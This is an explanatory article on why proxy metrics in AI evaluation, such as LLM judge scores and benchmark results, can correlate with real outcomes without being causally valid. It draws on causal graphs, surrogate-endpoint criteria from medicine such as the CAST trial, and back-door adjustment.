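# Confounding in evaluation data: why a proxy that correlates with the outcome may not be causally valid

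## How a proxy and an outcome can correlate when neither affects the other

In machine learning evaluation, a proxy is a quantity that evaluators measure in place of the outcome they care about. The outcome may be whether a reply solved a user's problem, or whether customers are still satisfied after a year. These outcomes take time and money to record, so evaluators use proxies that are quicker and cheaper to measure, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), a click, or a rating from a judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs). *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) states that teams use cheap judges by default, and that uncalibrated scores can reverse the ranking of the systems being compared.

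People usually defend a proxy by pointing out that it correlates with the outcome. An evaluator gathers past cases in which both were measured and computes the correlation coefficient, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and most people would be satisfied with 0.8. These cases are a static sample, which means that someone collected them once, under one way of producing and selecting them, without deliberately changing anything.

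A proxy and an outcome can correlate because a third quantity, called a common cause or confounder, influences both. If neither affects the other, raising the proxy without changing the confounder leaves the outcome where it was. A high correlation in a static sample still supports predictions about further cases that arise in the same way, so how much the confounder matters depends on what the evaluator wants the proxy for.

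Suppose a company's AI assistant answers technical questions. A judge scores each reply (M), and some days later the company records how well the customer did (user success, Y). Questions also differ in how easy they are (U). Easy questions tend to get tidy, high-scoring replies, and the customers who ask them tend to succeed, so M and Y correlate. If nothing else connects M and Y, the company can raise M by polishing the replies, but this won't improve Y.

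### Equations, arrows and interventions

Ordinary statistics has no notation for distinguishing causation from correlation. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the probability calculus cannot express the sentence "symptoms do not cause diseases"; it can express only that the two are correlated. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright combined equations with diagrams to express causal relationships.

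A structural equation assigns a value to a variable based on its causes. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, then y = βx + u means that the disease and some background factors u determine the severity of the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, but that doesn't mean the symptom causes the disease. Wright made the direction explicit by drawing an arrow from cause to effect. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by such arrows. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any influence, while a drawn arrow allows for an influence that may be zero.

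Pearl's do-notation covers the act of changing something. To work out do(M = m), delete the equation that normally produces M, put the constant m in its place, and leave every other equation alone. This gives two quantities that are easy to mix up:

- E(Y | M = m), the average success among cases whose score happened to be m;
- E(Y | do(M = m)), the average success if someone set the score to m in every case.

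The causal effect of M on Y is the difference in the second quantity between two settings of m. In the running example, setting the score to m means changing the text that the judge scores until it earns m, without directly changing anything else. Editing only the recorded score would not affect the outcome. An arrow from M to Y therefore stands for the influence on Y of whatever text features the judge scores.

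### Three models with the same correlation

Suppose all variables have mean zero and follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so their variances and covariances determine that distribution. Here are three accounts of how score and success arise.

**Model A, common cause.** Easiness U has variance 1. Score and success each equal easiness plus independent noise of variance 0.25:

M = U + e,  Y = U + e′

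Each has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The noises are independent of each other and of U, so the two quantities share only U, and their covariance is Var(U) = 1. Their correlation is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8.

**Model B, the score's features help the user.** The judge scores how clear the instructions are, and clear instructions solve problems. M has variance 1.25, and

Y = 0.8M + v, with v of variance 0.45.

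The variance of Y is 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.45 = 1.25 and the covariance is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the correlation is again 0.8.

In Model C, the outcome Y affects the proxy M (reverse causation). The judge scores the whole transcript, including the customer's last message, and a customer whose printer now works writes a grateful message that raises the score. Y has variance 1.25, and M = 0.8Y + w, where w has variance 0.45. The arithmetic is the same as in Model B, with M and Y swapped.

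Which of the three models holds makes no difference for prediction. In each, E(Y | M = m) = 0.8m, with a leftover variance of 0.45. A company that sees a score one unit above average can correctly expect success 0.8 units above average.

The intervention do(M = m) replaces the equation for the score M with M = m. In Model A, the equation Y = U + e′ is unchanged and does not contain m, so expected success remains 0. In Model B, Y = 0.8m + v, so expected success is 0.8m. In Model C, success is determined before the score, so the intervention does not change it.

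| Model | Graph | Correlation | Effect on Y of raising M by 1 | Effect on M of raising Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M ← U → Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | M → Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | M ← Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last two columns differ from row to row, so experiments on both variables would distinguish the models. In Model A, changing U also moves score and success together. If the company redesigns its help form so that questions arrive better described, score and success both rise by one unit for every unit of U. The score would track the effect of that redesign on success perfectly, but it would be misleading about the effect of polishing replies.

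A proxy can also affect the outcome and share a cause with it, which is probably more realistic. Keep M = U + e and let Y = 0.4M + 0.5U plus noise of variance 0.4. The variances and covariance are the same as before, and the effect of M on Y is 0.4. Or let Y = −0.2M + 1.25U plus noise of variance 0.1375, which might describe a judge that gives higher scores to padded answers. Each extra unit of score now lowers customers' success by 0.2 units, yet the correlation is still 0.8, so the correlation doesn't determine the size or sign of the effect.

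### Why more data of the same kind cannot separate them

The standard error of a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.011 with 1,000 cases and about 0.0004 with a million. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches 0.8, the value that all these models imply. Models A, B and C assign the same probability to any sample, so the ratio of their likelihoods is exactly 1 at any sample size. Someone who initially thought Model A twice as plausible as Model B should still think so after a million cases.

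Pearl writes the observed covariance of two variables scaled to variance 1 as β + Cov(u_M, u_Y), where β is the effect of M on Y and the second term is the covariance of the background factors behind each. Only the sum is measured, so different pairs of values can fit the same data. A covariance of 0.8 is 0 + 0.8 in Model A, 0.8 + 0 in Model B, and −0.2 + 1.0 in the padding example. Pearl calls a causal quantity identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the distribution of the observed variables also agree on that quantity. Without further assumptions, the effect of a proxy on an outcome is not identifiable.

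Data can sometimes help identify the causal structure. If the relation is linear, no hidden common cause exists and the noise is not Gaussian, the shape of the scatter gives some evidence of the causal direction, because a regression run the wrong way leaves errors that depend on the predictor. This inference depends on those assumptions, since with no restriction on the functions, any joint distribution of two quantities has a structural model in each direction. Measuring a third variable helps more. Model A implies that score and success are unrelated among equally easy questions, and if the company records easiness, its data could show that this is false.

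Data alone cannot establish that a variable is a confounder. Pearl shows that a confounder cannot be defined as anything associated with both proxy and outcome, because a mediator, meaning a variable on the causal path from M to Y, is also associated with both. If clear instructions help because customers then follow every step, "followed every step" fits that definition even though it is part of how the reply works. Telling confounders from mediators requires a judgement about causes before any adjustment (comparing cases that share a value of U).

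### Reichenbach's common cause principle

If correlation doesn't reveal which causal story is true, does it at least guarantee that there is one? The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought so. His common cause principle, published posthumously in 1956, concerns two events A and B that occur together more often than independence would allow, p(A and B) > p(A)p(B). It holds that A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case C meets four conditions:

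- given C, A and B are independent;
- given the absence of C, they are independent too;
- C makes A more probable;
- C makes B more probable.

Reichenbach described the two independence conditions by saying that C "screens off" A from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3%. On a night of bad food, though, the man's chance of being ill is 0.8 whether or not the lady is ill. In Model A, easiness is the common cause, as bad food is here.

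According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, the common cause principle does not imply that every common cause meets the principle's conditions, or that whatever meets them is a common cause. If the proxy M and the outcome Y have two common causes, holding one of them fixed leaves a correlation due to the other. And if a mediator carries the whole effect of M on Y, holding it fixed removes their correlation even though it is not a common cause.

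Philosophers also dispute whether the principle is true without exception. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory in which an irreducibly random process produces a chemical with probability 0.8, and a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Given that the process has started, the two occur together with probability 0.8, rather than the 0.64 that independence would give, so their common cause does not screen them off. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. A more ordinary exception matters more for evaluators. The principle requires A and B to be distinct events, and evaluation metrics often overlap. If a company's "user success index" includes the judge's score, the index and the score will correlate by construction.

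### Common causes in evaluation data

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found the pattern of Model A in a large set of real scores. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare model replies, with four replies to each prompt. A judge (GPT-5) scored every reply from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference labels stored with the replies. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 across all replies, but 0.27 among replies to the same prompt.

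The prompt accounts for the gap. Some prompts get poor replies from every system, so the judge's score and the label are both low whichever system replies. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. An overall correlation is the sum of a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part. Based on these percentages, the within-prompt part is roughly 0.06 of the 0.47, so nearly all of the correlation is agreement about which prompts go well. When Landesberg used the judge to pick the best of four replies, it achieved 21% of the gain that perfect picking would have brought over a random choice. The labels are stored scores, not records of anyone's success, so this is evidence about how a correlation arises, and only indirectly about users.

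The same thing happens when comparing whole models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. Researchers sometimes extract a general ability from many benchmarks, as psychologists do from batteries of tests. Kearns found that the dominant factor this produces appears to be a stand-in for model size. Bigger models do better on most benchmarks, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly across models even if they require different skills. That correlation doesn't guarantee that training a model of fixed size to do better on one benchmark will improve its score on the other.

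### Selection, chance and shared trends

Some correlations need no causal link of any kind between proxy and outcome, and no common cause either.

Selection is the easiest cause of such a correlation to overlook, because it happens before anyone analyzes the data. Pearl's example is two fair coins, tossed independently. If we keep only the tosses with at least one tail, the coins become dependent, because if one shows heads, the other must show tails. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The correlation here is negative (−0.5), but selection can also produce a positive one. Suppose a judge's pass or fail verdict and the customer's success are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being positive. An annotator then discards half the cases in which the two disagree because they look ambiguous. The correlation in the remaining cases is 0.33. Collecting more cases and filtering them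 in the same way will produce the same correlation.

Chance correlations, unlike those caused by confounding, shrink as the sample grows. But comparisons between models are often small, and with only ten models, two unrelated Gaussian quantities will show a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty. Anyone who tests fifty candidate proxies unrelated to the outcome on those ten models should expect two or three to pass that threshold, and may be tempted to report the best.

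When the cases are points in time, two variables can correlate because both follow a trend. The philosopher Elliott Sober observed that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so years with high values of one tend to have high values of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a misuse of the sample, not a refutation of Reichenbach's principle, because successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution. Monthly dashboard data have the same problem. Two metrics that each rise by one unit a month for two years, with unrelated monthly noise of variance 9, will correlate at about 0.84. The judge's average score may be rising because the company keeps changing its prompts, while user success may be rising because customers are getting used to the product.

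### Measurement noise

Confounding can create a correlation between a proxy and an outcome when neither affects the other, whereas independent noise in the proxy only weakens an existing correlation. In Model B, where the score's features do help users, suppose the recorded score equals M plus independent random error of variance 1.25. The covariance with success is still 1, but the recorded score has variance 2.5, so the correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.57 and the regression slope from 0.8 to 0.4. The effect of M itself has not changed. If the covariance between M and success were zero, adding independent noise to the score would leave it at zero.

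Better measurement does not prevent confounding by a common cause. In Model A, the terms e and e′ are measurement noise. Removing them raises the correlation between score and success from 0.8 to 1, but raising the score still has no effect on success.

Prompt differences inflated the overall correlation for Landesberg's judge, while a coarse scale hid some of what the judge could distinguish. The judge used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar replies ended in a tie. When the same judge compared two replies directly, its share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 matched pairs, though 500 of these were easy controls, which inflate the totals. On pairs where the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. The strength of a correlation is therefore not a reliable measure of how much useful signal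 a proxy contains.

Whether errors act as noise or as confounding depends on whether they are independent. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language-model judges share preferences, such as for long replies or a certain style, so their errors are correlated. Averaging their scores then helps much less than people expect. If five judges each have an error variance of 0.25 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 0.05. If 0.15 of each judge's 0.25 comes from a shared preference for length, the average has an error variance of 0.17, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.15. Worse, if the label used to validate the judge comes from a rater with the same preference, length becomes the U of Model A, and judge and label will agree for a reason unrelated to quality.

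Zhao and colleagues propose a way to separate quality from these shared habits using only the judges' scores, and report up to 26.8% less error than other ways of combining judges, across 12 benchmarks. For continuous scores, their method treats the strongest shared factor as quality by default. This is a causal assumption, and they suggest checking it against a small set of human ratings where it looks doubtful.

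## Deciding what the proxy will be used for

An evaluator who wants to validate a proxy should start by writing down the claim it has to support. "The judge's score is valid" is too vague to test. The company with the AI assistant might mean any of these:

- Customers who get low-scoring replies next month will fail more often than customers who get high-scoring ones.
- If version 2 of the assistant scores higher than version 1, more customers will succeed with version 2.
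- If engineers train the assistant to score as high as possible, more customers will succeed.

### Prediction, comparison and targets

The claim about next month's customers is a prediction about the same population, so a correlation is enough to support it, whatever produced the correlation. For instance, the company could use the score to decide which customers a human agent should call, although the correlation doesn't show whether the call would help them. The prediction may fail if the population changes, such as when the company starts selling to people with less technical experience.

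The claim about the two versions concerns the effects of an intervention, replacing version 1 with version 2. This may change both the score (M) and customers' success (Y). The comparison works only if the effect on M tracks the effect on Y.

This does not require M to affect Y. A thermometer reading doesn't warm a room, but someone can use it to compare two heaters, because the heaters change the reading by changing the temperature. Raising the reading directly, by holding a match under the bulb, leaves the room cold.

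Using the score as a target is riskier than using it to compare two versions. The engineers, or the training process they run, will search for whatever raises the score, and nobody knows in advance which changes will turn up. Some may raise the score without improving the outcome, as a match held under a thermometer's bulb raises the reading without warming the room. Evidence that the score tracked success under last year's changes may not apply to the new ones.

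### Causal validity for a class of changes

A proxy has causal validity for a stated class of changes if a change's effect on the proxy correctly predicts its effect on the outcome. For a change c, write

Δ_M(c) = E(M | do(c)) − E(M | do(no change))

and define Δ_Y(c) in the same way for the outcome. The proxy is causally valid for the class if some known rule takes Δ_M(c) to Δ_Y(c) for every change in it. How precise the rule must be depends on the decision. Deciding whether to release a change may only require the sign of Δ_Y, while deciding whether the change is worth its cost requires the size.

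In the common-cause model (Model A), a better help form that raises easiness U by 1 raises both the score M and the outcome Y by 1, while polishing the replies raises only M. The score is therefore valid for changes to the form but not for changes to the polish, which is why the definition has to mention the class of changes.

The regression slope from the static sample, 0.8, is wrong for both kinds of change. An extra unit of score brings 1 unit of success if it comes from the form and none if it comes from the polish.

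Real updates often mix the two. Suppose update P improves the form slightly, raising U by 0.1, and also restyles the replies, adding another 0.5 to the score. Update Q only improves the form, raising U by 0.4. P raises the score by 0.6 and success by 0.1, while Q raises both by 0.4. A company that picks the update with the higher score will pick P and get only a quarter of the improvement in success that Q would have brought.

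A testable version of the company's claim would specify the changes, the population and both quantities. For example, "Among our current business customers, when two versions of the assistant differ in their instructions, the one with the higher average score also has the higher success rate after 30 days." An experiment could show this to be false.

### Prentice's criterion

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. A trial that measures deaths or fractures may need thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The surrogate endpoint is a proxy in this sense, and the treatment corresponds to the change.

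Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A variable is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in their effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in their effect on the outcome". To make this checkable, he required the outcome to be independent of treatment once the surrogate is known. With X for the treatment, and leaving out the time dimension, this is

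P(Y | M, X) = P(Y | M).

In Prentice's own version, the rate of deaths or other events at any time must not depend on treatment, given the surrogate's history up to that time. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome.

The reasoning takes one line. The success rate under treatment X is an average over the possible values of the surrogate:

P(Y | X) = Σ_m P(Y | M = m, X) P(M = m | X).

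If the criterion holds, X drops out of the first factor, so treatment can affect Y only by changing the distribution of M. Suppose customers succeed 80% of the time when the judge passes a reply and 40% when the judge fails it, whichever version wrote the reply. A new version that raises the pass rate from 50% to 70% then raises success from 60% to 68%.

With more than two score levels, the inference holds in only one direction. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that, under the criterion, a change that affects the outcome must also affect the surrogate, but a change that affects the surrogate may not affect the outcome. For example, success might be 40% at low scores, 60% at medium scores and 40% at high scores, because the top-scoring replies are too long to follow. A version that turns low-scoring replies into high-scoring ones would then raise the average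 score and leave success unchanged. Prentice knew about such cancellations and excluded them by assumption. He expected the assumption to be usually harmless, but wrote that it needs to be justified by knowledge of how the outcome depends on the surrogate.

Prentice stressed that whether a variable is a surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, smoking history might be a surrogate for lung cancer in comparisons of educational programmes aimed at preventing it, but not in comparisons of preventive drugs.

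The criterion is hard to meet even in a favourable case. Prentice discussed whether diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for breast cancer deaths in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, and strict enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after the diagnosis.

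Evaluators can apply the criterion if they have an experiment that recorded version, score and success. They regress success on score and version, and check whether version still predicts success. In the common-cause model, polishing that adds 1 to every score fails this test, as it should, because polished replies have success 0.8 units lower than unpolished replies with the same score.

The same arithmetic shows two weaknesses in the criterion. First, a proxy can fail it and still be causally valid. When the better help form raises U by 1, the effects on M and Y match, but at any given score, customers who used the new form do 0.2 units better. This is because the score is a noisy reading of U and doesn't capture the whole improvement. Second, a proxy can pass by coincidence. Suppose an update polishes replies, adding 1 to the score, and separately speeds them up, adding 0.8 to success.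 Success at a given score is then the same for both versions, so the criterion holds, although none of the benefit came through anything the judge scores. The next update might polish replies without speeding them up, which would raise the score but not success. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* relates this kind of problem to common causes, which the model behind the criterion leaves out: comparing cases with the same surrogate value is not the same as setting that value by experiment.

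### Why a correlate may not be a surrogate

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, put the objection to ordinary practice in seven words: "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They argued that the treatment's effect on the surrogate must predict its effect on the outcome, which is a much stronger condition than correlation. They listed four ways in which a correlate can fail:

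- The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. It may be a side effect of the disease, as in the common-cause model.
- The disease harms patients along several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment acts on a path that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate misses its effect.
- The treatment affects the outcome in some way that has nothing to do with the disease.

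Fleming and DeMets thought that unintended effects of this last kind were usually the most plausible explanation. An AI assistant can also have such effects. A new version might write clearer instructions, which the judge scores higher, but take so long to reply that customers give up.

Sodium fluoride is one example. Women with osteoporosis have low bone density and break bones more often, and fluoride increases bone density. In a four-year randomised trial with 202 women, it raised density in the lower spine by 35%. The treated women had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle.

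Fleming and DeMets chose their cases to illustrate failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often surrogates fail. They also admitted that their explanations were speculative, because researchers rarely understand all the ways a disease or a drug acts. The cases do show that a treatment can do harm even when the biological story is sensible and the correlation is solid.

### The CAST trial

The best-known of these cases is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. After a heart attack, many people have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. According to Fleming and DeMets, such abnormal rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppress the extra beats, and US regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severely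 symptomatic rhythms. More than 200,000 people a year were taking them in the United States before anyone had tested whether they reduced deaths. The trial's *Preliminary report (1989)* said that premature beats were a risk factor for sudden death, but that nobody knew whether treating them reduced the risk.

The trial enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and who had at least six premature beats an hour with mild symptoms or none. It began in June 1987 at 27 centres and was double-blind, so neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking a drug. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly, and only those who responded were randomised. The researchers therefore knew that the drugs could improve the proxy in these patients.

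They stopped the encainide and flecainide parts in April 1989 because too many treated patients were dying. The final counts, after an average of ten months, were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on a drug, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. A second trial continued testing moricizine and also found an increased risk of death.

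Confounding may well explain part of the original correlation between premature beats and death, since a damaged heart can cause both. But if confounding were the whole explanation, suppressing the beats in CAST would have made no difference to deaths. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, so they must also have done harm, through a mechanism the investigators could not identify. The trial shows that the proxy was invalid for these drugs in these patients, without showing which causal model was right.

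*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from a narrow group of heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions. A finding that a proxy is invalid, like a finding that it is valid, is specific to the changes and population studied.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call the CAST pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate correlates positively with the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defined the term using a stronger version, in which the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome and not just a positive correlation with it. Even then, the treatment can make the outcome worse.

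The statistician Tyler VanderWeele worked out conditions sufficient to rule out the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as three questions, which an evaluator can ask about a change to an AI system.

**Might the change harm the outcome directly, without going through the proxy?** In Model B, raising the score by 1 unit raises success by 0.8 units. If a new version raises the score by 1 unit but also makes replies slower, which lowers success by 1 unit, the net effect on success is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 units.

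A common cause might explain the correlation between proxy and outcome. In the padding example, a common cause made score and success correlate at 0.8, although each extra unit of score lowered success by 0.2.

**Might the change improve the proxy only for people whose outcome doesn't depend on it?** This is the least obvious of the three, because it can produce the paradox without side effects or confounding. Suppose half the customers are experts, who succeed whatever reply they get, and half are beginners, whose chance of success rises by 4 percentage points with each extra point of score. Raising everyone's score by one point would then raise overall success by 2 percentage points. A new version uses more technical language, which raises the scores of replies to experts by 3 points and lowers the scores of replies to beginners by 1 point. The average score rises by 1 point, but overall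 success falls by 2 percentage points, because experts succeed as often as before and beginners' success rate falls by 4 percentage points.

If the answer to each question is "probably not", the evaluator has some reason to trust the proxy's direction. The answers rest on judgement about how the system works, although data can help. For example, breaking down results by type of customer would reveal the problem with the technical language. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the paradox, so a "maybe" doesn't mean that it will occur.

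### Agreement with human labels

Evaluators of language models often validate a measure by comparing it with labels from people. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that this isn't enough. They focus mainly on social science research that uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. A researcher might call the distance between two embeddings "novelty". Li and colleagues call this "measurement by renaming", because the distance may reflect topic, style or length.

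They support the argument with a proof. Suppose each text is generated from a construct c, which the researcher wants to measure, and a nuisance attribute z, such as topic, and that c and z are independent standard Gaussians. Then c′ = (c + z)/√2 and z′ = (c − z)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and a model that generates texts from c′ and z′ can produce exactly the same texts with the same probabilities. A method that learns only from the texts therefore cannot determine whether c or c′ is the construct. With more nuisance attributes, the same holds for any rotation of the construct and the attributes together.

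The measure c′ has the same correlation, 1/√2 or about 0.71, with the construct c and with the nuisance z. Many researchers would accept that correlation with c as validation. But rewriting texts to change only their topic, so that z rises by 1, raises c′ by 0.71 without changing c.

The proof covers learning from unlabelled text. Once people have labelled some texts for c, the labels can distinguish c from c′, because c′ fits accurate labels worse. The case against relying on human labels therefore also needs the premise that the labels may share the measure's errors. Li and colleagues describe a toxicity classifier that agrees with human raters partly because both treat African American English as toxic. They note that a correlation of 0.7 could come entirely from such a confounder. They ask instead for evidence that the score changes only when the construct does.

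Li and colleagues also examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts in text. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measures were stable. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from nuisance attributes, and none used causal methods to separate the two, though 14 took partial steps such as filtering or statistical controls. Only one gave solid evidence that its measure predicted an external outcome. The coding was coarse, and Li and colleagues recommend that future work use independent raters and report the raters' agreement, so the exact counts deserve less weight than the general pattern.

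Li and colleagues' worked example shows how hard it is to tell a nuisance attribute from the construct. They built a measure of gratitude from embeddings and tested it on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts with human emotion labels. Features meant to represent topic explained 78% of the variation in the measure, while length and style explained 2%. They took this as a sign that nuisance attributes largely account for the measure. But they built the topic features from the words in each text, and the highest-scoring texts were ones like "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", so the topic features probably contain much of the gratitude itself. Adding the measure to the nuisance features still improved prediction of the human labels, raising the chance of ranking a grateful text above a non-grateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%.

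### Is correlation enough in practice?

Every measure is imperfect, but one that correlates highly with the outcome is good enough for prediction and avoids the expense of waiting for outcomes. If the raters and the texts stay the same, the toxicity classifier will keep predicting what the raters would say, no matter why it agrees with them. The company can likewise keep using the score to choose which customers to call.

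Even a very high correlation between a proxy and the outcome doesn't make the proxy safe for choosing between systems. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make (2003)* shows that the risk remains even when the correlation is 1 within each treatment group. Suppose that success, on a scale from 0 to 100, is exactly 0.9 times the proxy score for every reply from the old system and 0.7 times the score for every reply from the new one. If the old system's average score is 70 and the new one's is 80, average success falls from 63 to 56 with the new system, even though the score predicts success perfectly within each system.

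A proxy can mislead when it lumps together cases of different severity. In a trial of finasteride, a drug for preventing prostate cancer, fewer men in the treated group had the disease, but a larger fraction had the high-grade form, which is more likely to kill. Similarly, a new version of a system that makes fewer but more serious mistakes could mislead an evaluator who counts errors.

A better defence of a proxy than correlation is that it has correctly predicted the effects of past changes, but this evidence carries over only to similar changes. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but it increases these events. Someone who had validated cholesterol as a proxy using only statins would have wrongly predicted that hormone therapy would reduce them.

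Past results can also show how little a plausible proxy adds. Fleming and DeMets describe Fleming's earlier review of 16 large AIDS trials, which looked at the CD4 count, a count of immune cells that HIV destroys. Treatment slowed progression to AIDS or death in eight of the trials, and the CD4 count improved significantly in seven of those eight. It also improved significantly in six of the eight trials in which treatment did not help. So treatment worked in seven of the 13 trials with a good CD4 result, or 54%, compared with 50% of all 16 trials. The numbers are small, but they don't support the idea that the CD4 count was good enough for practical purposes.

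The practical reply is stronger when a mistake does little harm and somebody will measure the outcome later. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in early trials, where researchers decide which treatments deserve a full trial. Similarly, a company with twenty candidate versions could use the judge to pick four and test those on customers. A misleading score would waste some of the tests, but the company would still choose which version to release based on customers' success.

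Screening can also discard good candidates, and the mistake goes unnoticed because no one tests them further. Researchers planned a short trial of interferon-gamma for children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. The trial would have measured only whether the drug restored the cells' ability to kill. Before it began, the researchers redesigned it to run long enough to count serious infections. The drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, but it reduced serious infections by 70%.

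## Finding common causes and adjusting the data for them

An evaluator who has only a static sample can still try to remove the part of a correlation that comes from common causes by comparing cases in which those causes have the same values. The arithmetic is easy, but listing the causes is harder because it requires knowing how the data were produced.

### Listing the candidates

It helps to decide first what one row of the data represents, because that determines what can vary. If every row is a reply from the same model, general capability is constant and can't confound anything. If every row is a different model, it is probably the main suspect, as model size was in Kearns's leaderboard data. Then:

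1. List everything that influences the proxy.
2. Separately, list everything that influences the outcome.
3. Mark whatever appears on both lists. Also look one step further back, because two different entries may share a cause. The judge's prompt and customers' familiarity with the product both change with the date, for example.
4. For each candidate, ask whether it was already fixed before the assistant wrote its reply. If not, the reply may have caused it, which would make it a mediator.
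5. Write down what determined whether a case entered the data at all.

For the company with the AI assistant, the result might look like this:

| Candidate | How it might affect the score | How it might affect success |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Hard questions get muddled replies | Hard problems often stay unsolved |
| General capability | Stronger models score higher on most tests | Stronger models solve more problems |
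| Calendar time | Engineers keep revising the prompts | Customers get used to the product |
| User type | Experts ask precise questions, which get better replies | Experts often succeed anyway |
| Answer length | Judges tend to prefer long replies | Length may add a missing step, or bury it |

The causal graph should include every candidate common cause, even unmeasured ones, with an arrow wherever one variable might influence another. Answer length fits awkwardly among these candidates because it is a property of the reply rather than of the situation that produced it.

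### Easy and hard tasks

Suppose a judge passes or fails the replies to 200 tasks, 100 easy and 100 hard. It passes 90 of the replies to easy tasks and 10 of the replies to hard tasks. Customers succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard tasks, whether the reply passed or failed.

| | Successes among passes | Successes among fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
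| All tasks | 83 of 100 (83%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

The judge's verdict correlates with success at about 0.56 in the pooled data, but the correlation is zero within each difficulty level. The pooled gap of 83% to 27% arises because the verdicts track how easy the task is, without distinguishing replies that help from those that don't.

### The back-door formula

The probability of any combination of difficulty u, verdict m and outcome y can be written as a product:

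P(u, m, y) = P(u) P(m | u) P(y | m, u).

If difficulty is the only common cause, each factor describes how one variable gets its value. The intervention do(M = m) replaces the process that produces the verdict, so the factor P(m | u) drops out and the other two stay as they were:

P(u, y | do(M = m)) = P(u) P(y | m, u).

Summing over difficulty gives the back-door adjustment formula:

P(y | do(M = m)) = Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u).

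The ordinary conditional probability differs only in its weights:

P(y | m) = Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u | m).

Among passes, 90% of tasks are easy, so the ordinary success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. The adjusted rate uses the proportion of easy tasks in the whole sample, 50%, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. The adjusted rate for fails is also 55%, so the estimated effect of the verdict is zero.

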